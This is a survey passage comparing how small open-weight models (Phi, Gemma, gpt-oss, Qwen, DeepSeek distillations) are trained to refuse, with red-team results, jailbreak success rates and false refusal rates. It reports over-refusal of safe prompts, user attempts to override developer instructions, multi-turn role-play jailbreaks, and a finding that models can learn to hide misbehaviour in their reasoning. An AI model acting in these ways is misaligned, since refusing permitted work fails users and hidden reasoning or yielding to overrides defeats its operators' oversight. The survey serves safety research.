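Microsoft tested the finished models with simulated conversations in which an AI attacker tried to obtain harmful content. GPT-4 scored each answer for severity from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). In the first two rows of the table below, answers counted as harmful if they scored 3 or higher, and in the jailbreak row if they scored 1 or higher. The last two rows come from XSTest, a public test of excessive caution with 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Phi-2 is a Microsoft model that predates the cycle. All figures are percentages.

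| | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Phi-3-small (7B) | Phi-3-medium (14B) | Llama 3 Instruct (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers when asked to continue harmful text | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Harmful answers when asked to summarise harmful text | 14.4 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks | 15.0 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 1.5 | 75.0 | 96.5 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
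| Refusals of safe prompts | 0.4 | 23.2 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 2.4 |

The three Phi-3 models scored similarly on harmful content, and none of the first three rows improves steadily with size. The smallest model did best on summaries, and the largest did worst on continuations. Safety training therefore mattered more than size between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, although the 75% reduction was measured on a different set of prompts. The effect of any single round of red teaming and retraining is unknown.

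Refusals varied much more. Phi-3-small refused 193 of the 200 unsafe prompts, Phi-3-medium 158 and Phi-3-mini 150. Size cannot explain this order, because Phi-3-small is the middle model by size. It also refused more safe prompts than the other two, so its training probably left it more cautious in general. Haider and colleagues do not say whether all three models received the same mixture of safety data.

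The smallest model, Phi-3-mini, and the largest, Phi-3-medium, are easier to compare. The number of unsafe prompts they refused differed by only eight, which could be chance, but Phi-3-mini refused 58 safe prompts and Phi-3-medium refused 31. This fits Meta's finding that a smaller Llama 3 model had more trouble refusing harmful prompts without also refusing borderline ones. Microsoft also used ToxiGen to measure how well the models detect hate speech. Scores rose with model size, from 0.764 to 0.827 to 0.855, which supports Meta's explanation. However, the largest model did not refuse unsafe prompts most often.

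Llama 3 8B shows that a model of this size can avoid most false refusals. It refused about as many unsafe prompts as Phi-3-medium but only 6 of the safe ones. Haider and colleagues describe Llama as slightly better than Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts.

Phi-2 gave harmful answers more often than any Phi-3 model in the first three rows, but the gap on jailbreaks is only a few percentage points. Phi-2 refused 1.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 75% for the slightly larger Phi-3-mini. A large rise in refusals can accompany a modest fall in measured harm. The two models also differ in ways other than the repeated red teaming and retraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that process.

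### Phi-4

Microsoft continued the practice with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes one round of SFT followed by two of DPO. The SFT data included safety examples, but the report does not give their number. For DPO, it gives only a combined count of safety examples and examples that teach the model to admit when it does not know an answer. These made up 3,000 of about 250,000 pairs in the first DPO round (roughly 1%) and 43,842 of about 842,000 in the second (roughly 5%).

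The AI Red Team then spent two weeks attacking the model, again acting as both ordinary and adversarial users. It found that Phi-4 behaved much like the Phi-3 models and held up well against jailbreaks, encoded prompts and longer attacks. It also found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further rounds of safety training. Abdin and colleagues do not name the behaviours, give the number of rounds, or report any test of the model before and after this training.

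Abdin and colleagues compare the finished model with Phi-3 on the simulated conversations. Phi-3-medium is the best match because it has the same size and nearly the same architecture. Between Phi-3-medium and the finished model, harmful answers to jailbreaks fell from 11.1% to 7.3%, and reproduction of protected material such as books and songs fell from 25.1% to 12.1%. But harmful continuations rose from 1.0% to 3.6%, the highest rate of any model in the comparison, which included two versions of Mistral 7B. They do not explain the increase.

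On jailbreaks and continuations, the change between these two 14B models is larger than the spread across the three sizes of Phi-3. Training can evidently move these rates in either direction while size stays fixed. Safety tuning may not be the only cause, since Microsoft also changed the pretraining data, and Phi-4's data relies heavily on text written by other models. The judge may have changed too. The Phi-3 figures are identical in both reports, but the first report lists GPT-4 as the judge and the second lists GPT-4o.

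### Phi-4-mini and the newest models

The two-week exercise covered the 14B model, so its findings do not automatically apply to the smaller Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini reached many people who never chose to download a language model, because Microsoft built it into its Edge browser. In November 2026 Microsoft replaced it there with Aion Instruct, an open-weight model with 2.3 billion parameters (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Aion will also replace Phi Silica, the 3.8-billion-parameter model in Windows, according to Microsoft's post *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026). The post promised a technical report but gave no date.

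Little safety information about Aion is available so far. Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model card, reports Microsoft's warning that the model may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks and that several safety measures still need to improve. It also mentions that Microsoft plans to pair the Windows version with a separate content-moderation model.

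The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a Microsoft model that takes both images and text. The model's safety training used examples written by Microsoft and public datasets, including WildGuard for refusing harmful requests and Hateful Memes for recognising hateful images. Microsoft then ran automated red teaming, and the model broke its safety policies in 1.4% of text tests and 4.5% of tests with images. The report's safety section does not describe repeated rounds of attack and retraining or give a false refusal rate. It also does not state how severe an answer had to be to count as a violation, so the 1.4% cannot be compared with the Phi-3 or Phi-4 results.

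### Protection beyond the red team's findings

This kind of cycle repairs the failures that testers find. The 75% reduction does not show whether the cycle also protects against other attacks, because Microsoft measured it on the red team's own prompts. Haider and colleagues do not say whether they kept those prompts, or close variants of them, out of the training data. Suppose a red team finds 100 prompts that draw harmful answers, and only 25 still do after retraining. A new team writing 100 fresh prompts on the same topics might succeed with 60, and only this second test would show how much of the improvement carries over.

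The benchmarks are somewhat better evidence because Microsoft ran them separately from the red teaming, but it also used them to choose between release candidates. A developer who tests ten versions and releases the one with the best score tends to overstate how safe that version is, because part of its lead is luck.

The Phi-3.5 update came out in August 2024. Fluent speakers attacked the larger of its two models, Phi-3.5-MoE, by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. But a role-play spread over several turns got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language. Red teaming had included long conversations since Phi-3, but the released model still had this weakness.

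Refusal rates also varied between languages. On a set of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini refused 88.1% in German, 69.1% in Chinese and 60.0% in Japanese. The larger model refused more in Japanese (71.4%) and slightly fewer in Chinese (65.9%). Some of the answers that were not refusals may have been safe. Haider and colleagues warn that safety training in English may transfer less well to other languages, and they did little testing in languages with less training data.

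The red team tested Phi-4 with one attack outside its usual methods. It used an automated search to find strings of text that bypassed Phi-3-medium's refusals, and these strings did not work on Phi-4. This is weak evidence of broader protection, because a string fitted to one model can fail on another for reasons unrelated to safety. Anyone with Phi-4's weights can run the search on Phi-4 itself, but Abdin and colleagues report no such test. Independent researchers have since measured attack success rates for Phi models in the comparison of 59 small models, and others have automated the whole loop of attack and retraining.

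Abdin and colleagues write that safety training reduced the models' problems but did not fully resolve them, and that finding further risks will take more red teaming. Haider and colleagues advise developers to add their own safety classifiers and to limit the length of conversations, because the models can become inconsistent in long ones. They defend the release of the weights partly by arguing that Phi-3 added little to the overall risk, since larger models and other public information were already available.

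## Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss: one family released at several sizes

Like Microsoft's three Phi-3 models, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss allow comparisons between sizes within one family. Google has published four generations of Gemma, with models from 1 billion to 31 billion parameters. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, one with about 21 billion parameters and one with about 117 billion. The few safety scores in Google's technical reports differ so little between sizes that chance could explain the gaps. OpenAI's smaller model gave slightly more unsafe answers than its larger one and, in several tests, was much worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

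### How Google trains Gemma

Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024) describes the first Gemma models, which have 2 and 7 billion parameters and draw on the research behind Gemini, Google's closed model family. Google has followed the same basic steps since then, filtering the pretraining text, fine-tuning the model on example answers and then using reinforcement learning.

For Gemma 1, Google used simple rules and trained classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text from the pretraining data, whereas Meta chose to leave toxic text in the data for Llama 2. The SFT data paired English prompts with answers from people and other models, and Google deleted model-written answers that were unsafe or toxic. To choose between data mixtures, Google had a larger model compare each candidate model's answers with those of a baseline model. Some of the prompts tested safety. After SFT, Google trained the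 model further with RLHF.

Gemma's training data also includes examples that teach the model to refuse when it would otherwise make something up. Google DeepMind found that such examples improved factual accuracy without making the model worse at other tasks. A tester who counts every refusal will therefore include some that have nothing to do with harm.

The second generation, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, relied much more on distillation. As Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) explains, the 2B and 9B models learned from a larger teacher during pretraining, while Google trained the 27B model from scratch. The loss for this kind of distillation is

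$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = -\sum_{v} \pi_T(v\mid c)\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $v$ is a possible next token, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. In ordinary pretraining, the student learns only from the token that came next in the text, while in distillation it also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave every other token. In a trial with a 2B model, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. As with Llama 3.2, distillation during pretraining makes a small model more capable but does not teach it to refuse.

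Larger models also shaped how Gemma 2 answers requests. Most of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger teacher model, and Google added on-policy distillation. The reward model for RLHF was about ten times the size of the model being trained. A 2B model could therefore learn to refuse from a model much better at judging harm, but once downloaded it has to recognise harmful requests on its own.

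Gemma 3 comes in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), all four models learned from a teacher model in both pretraining and post-training. The reinforcement learning stage used rewards to improve mathematics, coding and other skills, while also aiming to minimise harmful output.

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment of Google's training-data disclosures. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models with post-training similar to Gemma 3's. The main change is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google presents this mode as an aid to mathematics and coding and does not connect it with refusal. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemma 4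 is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so it did not inherit refusals from Gemma 3's weights.

### Gemma's safety scores at different sizes

Google had human raters compare answers from Gemma 1.1, an update of the first generation, with those of Mistral 7B Instruct. On about 400 prompts that tested basic safety, the 7B Gemma won 63.5% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 60.7% to 66.1%) and the 2B model won 60.1% (57.3% to 62.8%), counting ties as half a win. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the 3.4-point gap is about −0.5 to 7.3 points, so the two models may not differ.

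The same two models differed far more in following instructions than in safety. The 7B model won 61.2% of the instruction-following comparisons, and the 2B model won 45.0%.

Raters compared Gemma 2 with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models, on a set of safety prompts. The table gives their verdicts in per cent.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 37.4 | 10.8 | 51.8 | 42.8 |
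| Gemma 2 2B | 53.0 | 9.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.2 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.6 | 10.8 | 39.6 | 55.0 |

The safety scores of the three Gemma 2 models are within 2.8 points of each other, and the largest model has the lowest score. The newer 2B model beat the older 7B model by almost 15 points. The change in training therefore mattered more than size, as it did between Phi-3-medium and Phi-4. Google DeepMind does not report the number of prompts or confidence intervals, and the 9B model's results add up to only 95.7%.

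A win rate is also a poor measure of how often a model gives harmful answers, since raters may prefer one of two safe answers for its tone. The automatic toxicity benchmarks for Gemma 2 are inconclusive. From the 2B to the 27B model, average toxicity rose slightly on one benchmark (from 8.16 to 8.84) and fell on another (from 48.32 to 38.42), and neither measures refusals.

### What Google leaves out

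Google measures violation rates by writing large numbers of synthetic adversarial prompts and having people label the answers, but its technical reports on Gemma 2, 3 and 4 describe the results only in words. Google DeepMind states that Gemma 4, tested without safety filters, produced "minimal policy violations" at every size and improved on earlier generations while keeping unjustified refusals low. "Minimal" could describe both, say, a 0.2% rate for the 31B model and a 2% rate for the smallest.

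The reports on these three generations also omit the number of safety examples, their share of the training mixture and whether that share varies with model size. Meta used a larger share of safety examples for its 8B model than for its 70B model. If Google did something similar, the extra safety training could explain why its small models perform about as well as its larger ones.

Google also changed its content rules. For Gemma 2 and 3, it listed six kinds of content that the models should not produce, including medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus and personal information that could lead to harm. The list for Gemma 4 has five kinds and includes neither of these. An improvement between generations is hard to interpret without knowing which list the testers applied.

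In the Gemma 3 report, Google DeepMind argues that testing a more capable model thoroughly often gives enough assurance about less capable ones, and it ran fewer evaluations on that basis. The argument works well for dangerous knowledge, since a 1B model is unlikely to know more about chemical weapons than a 27B model from the same family. But a smaller model may be worse at recognising what it should refuse, as Meta's 8B model seemed to be, so the argument is weak for refusal. Attack success rates for individual Gemma models have to come from outside tests, such as the comparison of 59 small models.

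### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few parts of the network process each token. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token. The smaller has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Even the 20B model is not small by total parameter count, but it runs on machines with 16 GB of memory.

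OpenAI first filtered harmful material, in particular hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining text. It then taught the models to refuse through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over written safety rules before answering. In ordinary SFT, the model sees only requests paired with refusals and must infer what the refused requests have in common. If a user asks how to open a front door without a key, a model trained with deliberative alignment might reason that its rules forbid helping a burglar, but that people also lock themselves out, so it can safely suggest a locksmith.

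Such reasoning should help most with borderline requests, but only if the model reasons well enough to apply the rules. Other researchers have taught safety reasoning to models with just 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI does not state how much safety data it used for gpt-oss or whether the two sizes received the same amount.

OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the content of the written reasoning. Its earlier research had found that a model under such pressure could learn to hide its thinking while still misbehaving. The reasoning may therefore include text that breaks OpenAI's policies, and anyone who runs the model can read it. OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users.

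The models also learned an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. OpenAI collected examples in which these messages conflicted and trained the models to follow the higher-ranking one. For example, if a homework app's developer message forbids medical advice, the model should follow that rule even if a student tells it to ignore the message.

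Later fine-tuning by others can undo the safety tuning of any model with downloadable weights, a risk that OpenAI studied before it released gpt-oss.

### The 20B and 120B models side by side

OpenAI used language models to grade the answers and reported the share that did not break its policies. A refusal and a safe, helpful answer both count as successes. The instruction hierarchy tests measure how often the model followed the higher-ranking message. All figures below are percentages, and the averages weight every category within a test equally.

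| Test | Categories | 120B | 20B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disallowed content | 8 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 1.4 |
| Production benchmarks | 11 | 88.2 | 84.8 | 3.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 4 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| Instruction hierarchy | 6 | 90.0 | 81.1 | 8.9 |

The standard test contains direct requests for forbidden content. OpenAI considers it too easy to be useful for tracking further progress, because its recent models score close to 100%. The 20B model still gives unsafe answers about three times as often as the 120B model (2.0% versus 0.6%).

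The production benchmarks are harder and use longer conversations that resemble real use. The 120B model did better in eight of the eleven categories. Its lead was largest on sexual content involving minors (96.7% against 86.6%), and it also had a clear lead on illicit violent activity (81.7% against 74.4%). The 20B model did better on personal data, extremism and non-violent hate.

OpenAI does not report the number of prompts or a margin of error for these tests. For the production benchmarks, treating the eleven categories as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval of about 0.5 to 6 points for the larger model's average lead of 3.4 points. The larger model was therefore probably safer on this test, but perhaps only slightly.

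The jailbreak gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. On prompts about non-violent crime, the 120B model scored 97.9% and the 20B model 96.0%. A tester would need more than 600 prompts per model to tell a gap of that size from random variation. But the 120B model led in all four jailbreak categories, which makes a small real difference more likely.

Size mattered most in the instruction hierarchy tests. When a developer message prohibited a phrase and the user tried to trick the model into saying it, the 120B model resisted 90.9% of the time and the 20B model 66.1%. About 20 attempts per model would be enough to distinguish a gap this large from chance. The 20B model was also 14.1 points worse at resisting users who tried to make it say "access granted" in violation of the system message, but it was better at keeping the system message secret (88.1% against 83.2%).

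This weakness affects safety because developers often use system or developer messages to add safety rules, as Meta did when it evaluated Llama 2-Chat. OpenAI warns that such messages may protect gpt-oss less well than they protect o4-mini, one of its closed models. Judging by these figures, the warning applies especially to the 20B model.

Both gpt-oss models did better on the production benchmarks than o4-mini, which averaged 82.6%, and GPT-4o, which averaged 81.2%. Even the 20B open-weight model was slightly safer on this test than these two models, which OpenAI hosts itself. The model card has no false refusal rate, so some of this advantage could come from excessive caution.

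### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, another pair of open-weight models, fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models to classify content. A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI does not intend these models for chat, but anyone can use them that way, so it repeated the earlier safety tests and published the scores in *Technical Report* (2025). The averages in this table are calculated as before.

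| Test | Safeguard 120B | Safeguard 20B | Gap | Gap in original gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disallowed content | 98.6 | 98.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Production benchmarks | 85.0 | 82.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 98.9 | 94.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Instruction hierarchy | 88.5 | 71.9 | 16.6 | 8.9 |

The new training barely changed the larger model's resistance to jailbreaks but lowered the smaller model's by almost three points. The gap between the two models on the instruction hierarchy tests nearly doubled. On the test with the forbidden phrase in a developer message, the 20B model's score fell from 66.1% to 43.9%, while the 120B model still scored 78.9%. (One column in OpenAI's table of these results repeats the 120B model's name, presumably in place of the 20B model's.) The smaller model may lose some learned behaviour more easily when a developer retrains it for another purpose, although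 the gap narrowed on both tests of disallowed content.

The smaller model scored lower on the same phrase test in both releases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the two releases are not independent experiments, because OpenAI built the second pair of models from the first.

The classification results also bear on Meta's explanation that larger models are better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones. The two safeguard models were almost equally good at spotting harmful content. OpenAI scored them with F1, which falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text. Both scored 82.9% on one dataset, and on another the 20B model scored 79.9% and the 120B model 79.3%. On a stricter test, where the model had to apply several policies correctly at once, the 120B model scored 46.3% and the 20B model 43.6%.

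A 20B model can therefore recognise harmful content about as well as a 120B model when given a written policy. Meta's explanation may still hold for an 8B model, or for a model that must detect harm while answering a request.

### Comparing the gaps in the two families

The smallest Gemma 2 model scored 2.5 points higher than the largest, which has about ten times as many parameters. If the uncertainty was similar to Gemma 1's, nearly three points either way for each score, this gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The smaller gpt-oss model did worse on average than the larger one in all three tests of harmful answers, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, but only the gap on the production test exceeds a rough estimate of the uncertainty.

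A point in Google's win rates does not measure the same thing as a point in OpenAI's tests, which count unsafe answers directly. If a small model gave harmful answers to 4% of prompts and a large one to 2%, the extra harmful answers would lower the small model's win rate by at most two points, which Google's comparisons could not distinguish from chance. OpenAI's tests could detect the difference with enough prompts. Google's results rule out a large loss of safety in the smaller models, but those models could still give twice as many harmful answers as the larger ones.

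The difference in size is also harder to define for gpt-oss. The 120B model has 5.6 times as many parameters as the 20B model but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token. If safe behaviour depends mainly on computation per token, the two models are close in size and a small gap between them would be unsurprising. If it depends on total parameters, the small gap is better evidence that safety tuning can work almost as well in a smaller model. This ambiguity doesn't arise with Gemma 2, because its models use all their parameters for every token.

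## Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek distillations: refusal lost and restored

Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in many small sizes, but its technical reports give few details about how it teaches them to refuse. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its large R1 model. DeepSeek's small Qwen versions comply with plain harmful requests more often than Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 chat models of similar size. Later projects added safety examples to this kind of training and got very low attack success rates, even for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

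### Safety data in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

Qwen2.5 comes in seven open-weight sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Alibaba fine-tuned the models on more than 1 million examples, then used DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes the fine-tuning data skill by skill, including long answers, mathematics, coding, tables, logic and translation between languages, but does not list refusal. The DPO stage used about 150,000 pairs from mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic, where Alibaba could check answers by running code or comparing them with a known solution. By contrast, Microsoft included safety data in both the fine-tuning and DPO stages for Phi-3.

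Safety appears in the last stage, as one of six criteria for the reward model. Human and automated labellers judged answers on truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. Llama 2 had a separate reward model for safety, but Alibaba describes only one reward model for all six. A refusal to explain burglary would score well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness, and Alibaba does not say how the labellers weighed the two.

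The reinforcement learning algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in Alibaba's case, and training compares their rewards. In the standard form, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Suppose a model refuses a burglary request once in eight attempts, and the refusal earns 1 while the other answers earn 0. The refusal then has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If the model complies all eight times and every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This kind of training therefore works best on refusals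 that the model already produces some of the time. Alibaba also gave priority to prompts whose answers varied most in score.

In its account of this training, Alibaba does not say how many harmful requests were in the data or whether the small models received a different mixture from the large ones, so readers cannot tell whether it compensated for model size, as Meta did with Llama 3.

Qwen3 followed in 2025, with models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba labelled over 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text for qualities such as subject, educational value and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. The report does not state how much unsafe text Alibaba removed. The main post-training recipe has two stages for reasoning, one for combining thinking with direct answers, and one for general reinforcement learning. Alibaba's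 overview of these stages does not mention safety.

The smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones instead, first by training on the larger models' answers and then through on-policy distillation. Alibaba found that this worked much better than reinforcement learning and used less compute. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the small Qwen3 models complied with direct harmful requests more often than the small Qwen2.5 models.

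According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used the same kind of distillation for the lightweight models in its image-reading series. The report's reinforcement learning tasks include mathematics, coding and visual puzzles. *PGuard* (2026) presents a guard that takes its safety signals from inside the chat model instead of running a separate classifier, and tests it on models including Qwen3.5-9B, a newer small model.

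### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba has published much more about its guard models than about the safety training of its chat models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in two versions. One version classifies a whole prompt or answer. The other checks each token as the chat model writes it, so a developer can stop a harmful answer before it is finished.

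Alibaba trained the version for whole texts on 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. It wrote many prompts in pairs, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. It used base models to generate unsafe answers because its safety-trained chat models rarely wrote any. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels.

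The guard sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, and a developer can choose whether to treat controversial text as safe. To find controversial examples, Alibaba trained guards on different balances of data and looked for texts on which they disagreed. It had found that doubling the share of safe examples made a guard more permissive. (Alibaba later describes a guard trained on extra safe examples as "strict", which contradicts this finding and is probably a mistake.) When Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse, it also found that the results were sensitive to the mix of data.

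The table gives average F1 scores, the measure that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Text to classify | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese answers | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Prompts in about 40 languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |

These averages overstate the performance of all three guards, because Alibaba counted whichever treatment of controversial text scored better on each benchmark, but the comparison between sizes is still informative. The 8B guard beats the 0.6B guard by only about two points in English, but by ten across many languages. A 0.6B model trained only for this task, on more than a million examples, can learn most of the distinction between harmful and harmless English text. Meta considered that distinction harder for its smaller chat model.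 A chat model has to learn it alongside everything else, usually from far fewer examples.

### Using the guard to retrain Qwen3-4B

Alibaba also used the 4B guard to reward the chat model Qwen3-4B in training. It had the chat model give eight answers to each of a set of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of plain and disguised requests. It dropped prompts whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, since these offered little to learn from. This left 13,700 training samples for the thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

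Alibaba compared two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if the guard rates both the reasoning and the final answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score $h$ from another model:

$$r = \begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the hybrid reward, a refusal usually scores higher than unsafe help, but a safe answer that offers something useful scores higher still. OpenAI's safe-completion training is based on the same idea.

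Alibaba tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. It used two judges other than its own guard model: the large Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, a classifier from outside the company. The percentages below are for the models with thinking turned off.

| | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as released | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
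| After training on the guard-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| After training on the hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

The released Qwen3-4B gave many unsafe answers to these prompts, although Alibaba had reported that its safety-trained models rarely do. Disguised requests probably explain much of the difference. Training with either reward made the model far safer without changing its size, and results were similar with thinking switched on.

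The hybrid model refused less often than the original and was still much safer. How much safer is uncertain, because one judge rated 13.5% of its answers unsafe and the other rated 1.9% unsafe. Alibaba does not say whether the refusal rate covers the harmful prompts, the harmless ones or both. The guard-only model's refusal rate was 96.6%, but its win rate on a benchmark of ordinary requests fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%, so it cannot have been refusing nearly everything.

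The training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so it is unclear how well the retrained model handles other kinds of attack. Retraining for safety also lowered the hybrid model's thinking-mode score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, from 55.9% to 51.2%.

### How DeepSeek's distillation weakened refusals

DeepSeek-R1 is a large model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. To make smaller models reason in the same way, DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning traces and answers, using supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters came from Qwen2.5-Math, a series specialised in mathematics.

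Distillation, like any SFT on a larger model's outputs, can weaken the student's refusals if the training examples contain few of them. Training on R1's traces also teaches the student to start every reply by working on the problem. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the distilled models' traces on harmful questions began with a phrase like "Okay, so I need to figure out", followed by the question.

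The opening of a response matters because a language model chooses each token based on the ones it has already written. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests when it starts by considering whether to help, but only 20% when it starts by solving the problem. If it starts by solving the problem 5% of the time, it refuses about 87% of harmful requests overall. Fine-tuning that raises the 5% to 95% would cut refusals to about 24%, even if the refusal rate after each kind of opening stayed the same.

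Wang and colleagues put 70 harmful questions directly to the distilled models. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.271 (19 questions) for the 1.5B model and 0.514 (36 questions) for the 7B model. For comparison, the 0.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 chat models had ASRs of 0.129 and 0.143. Al Hasan and Biswas used different prompts and measured a harmful compliance rate of 29.71% for the 7B distillation.

The larger distilled model did worse, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 17 questions. Both models learned from R1's traces, and the larger size did not make up for what those traces lacked. The 7B model may also be better at writing answers that the classifier labels harmful. In the earlier example, a model's garbled output hid its failure to refuse.

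Wang and colleagues conclude that the distilled models are more vulnerable than the models they came from. However, the 59 models in their main tests include Qwen2.5's chat models but not Qwen2.5-Math. The Math models may have had weaker refusals to begin with, in which case distillation removed less of their refusal behavior than the comparison suggests.

The distilled 1.5B model was safer in some respects than the Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size. Averaged over direct requests and 11 kinds of attack, its ASR was 0.289, compared with 0.403 for the chat model. An automated attack that evolves long jailbreak templates succeeded about 26% of the time against the distilled model and 74% against the chat model. In conversations that escalate gradually, the rates were 19% and 43%. The distilled model did better against eight of the 11 attacks. It did worse on direct requests and against two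 attacks, one of which uses jailbreak templates written by people.

One reason may be that the distilled model follows complicated instructions less well. Wang and colleagues found that several weak model families resisted elaborate attacks because they lost track of the attacker's goal. The test set-up may also have contributed, because it cut off every reply at 512 tokens, and a model that reasons at length may not have reached its answer by then.

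### STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1

If missing safety data caused the problem, adding it should help. Wang and colleagues tested this on two other 1.5B models, from the projects STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1. Both learned from teacher models in the R1 family, but their training data also included reasoning about whether a request is safe to answer.

| 1.5B model | Average ASR over 12 kinds of prompt |
|---|---|
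| DeepSeek's distillation | 0.289 |
| STAR-1 | 0.067 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 0.016 |

STAR-1's full title gives the size of its training data as "1k", or about 1,000 examples. Bianchi and colleagues needed about as many safety examples for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, so a 1.5B model may not need far more. STAR-1's examples are longer, though, because they contain reasoning as well as a reply.

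The three models in the table are the same size and have related teachers, so comparing them gives good evidence that the content of the distillation data matters. The projects may also have differed in training methods and amount of data, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

Low attack success rates alone do not show that the repaired models are better to use. Alibaba's guard-only model reached nearly perfect safety by refusing almost all of the prompts in at least part of its test. Wang and colleagues measured how harmful, varied and fluent the answers were, which does not show how often RealSafe-R1 refuses harmless questions. Its result of 0.016 could come from correctly refusing harmful requests, from refusing too much, or from both.

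### EASE: reasoning only when the request needs it

Safety reasoning also slows a model down. If it is trained to deliberate about every request, it will write hundreds of extra tokens before answering a simple question, which is a burden on a phone. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the protection while avoiding most of the delay. They tested their two-phase method on Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and on Llama 3.2 3B.

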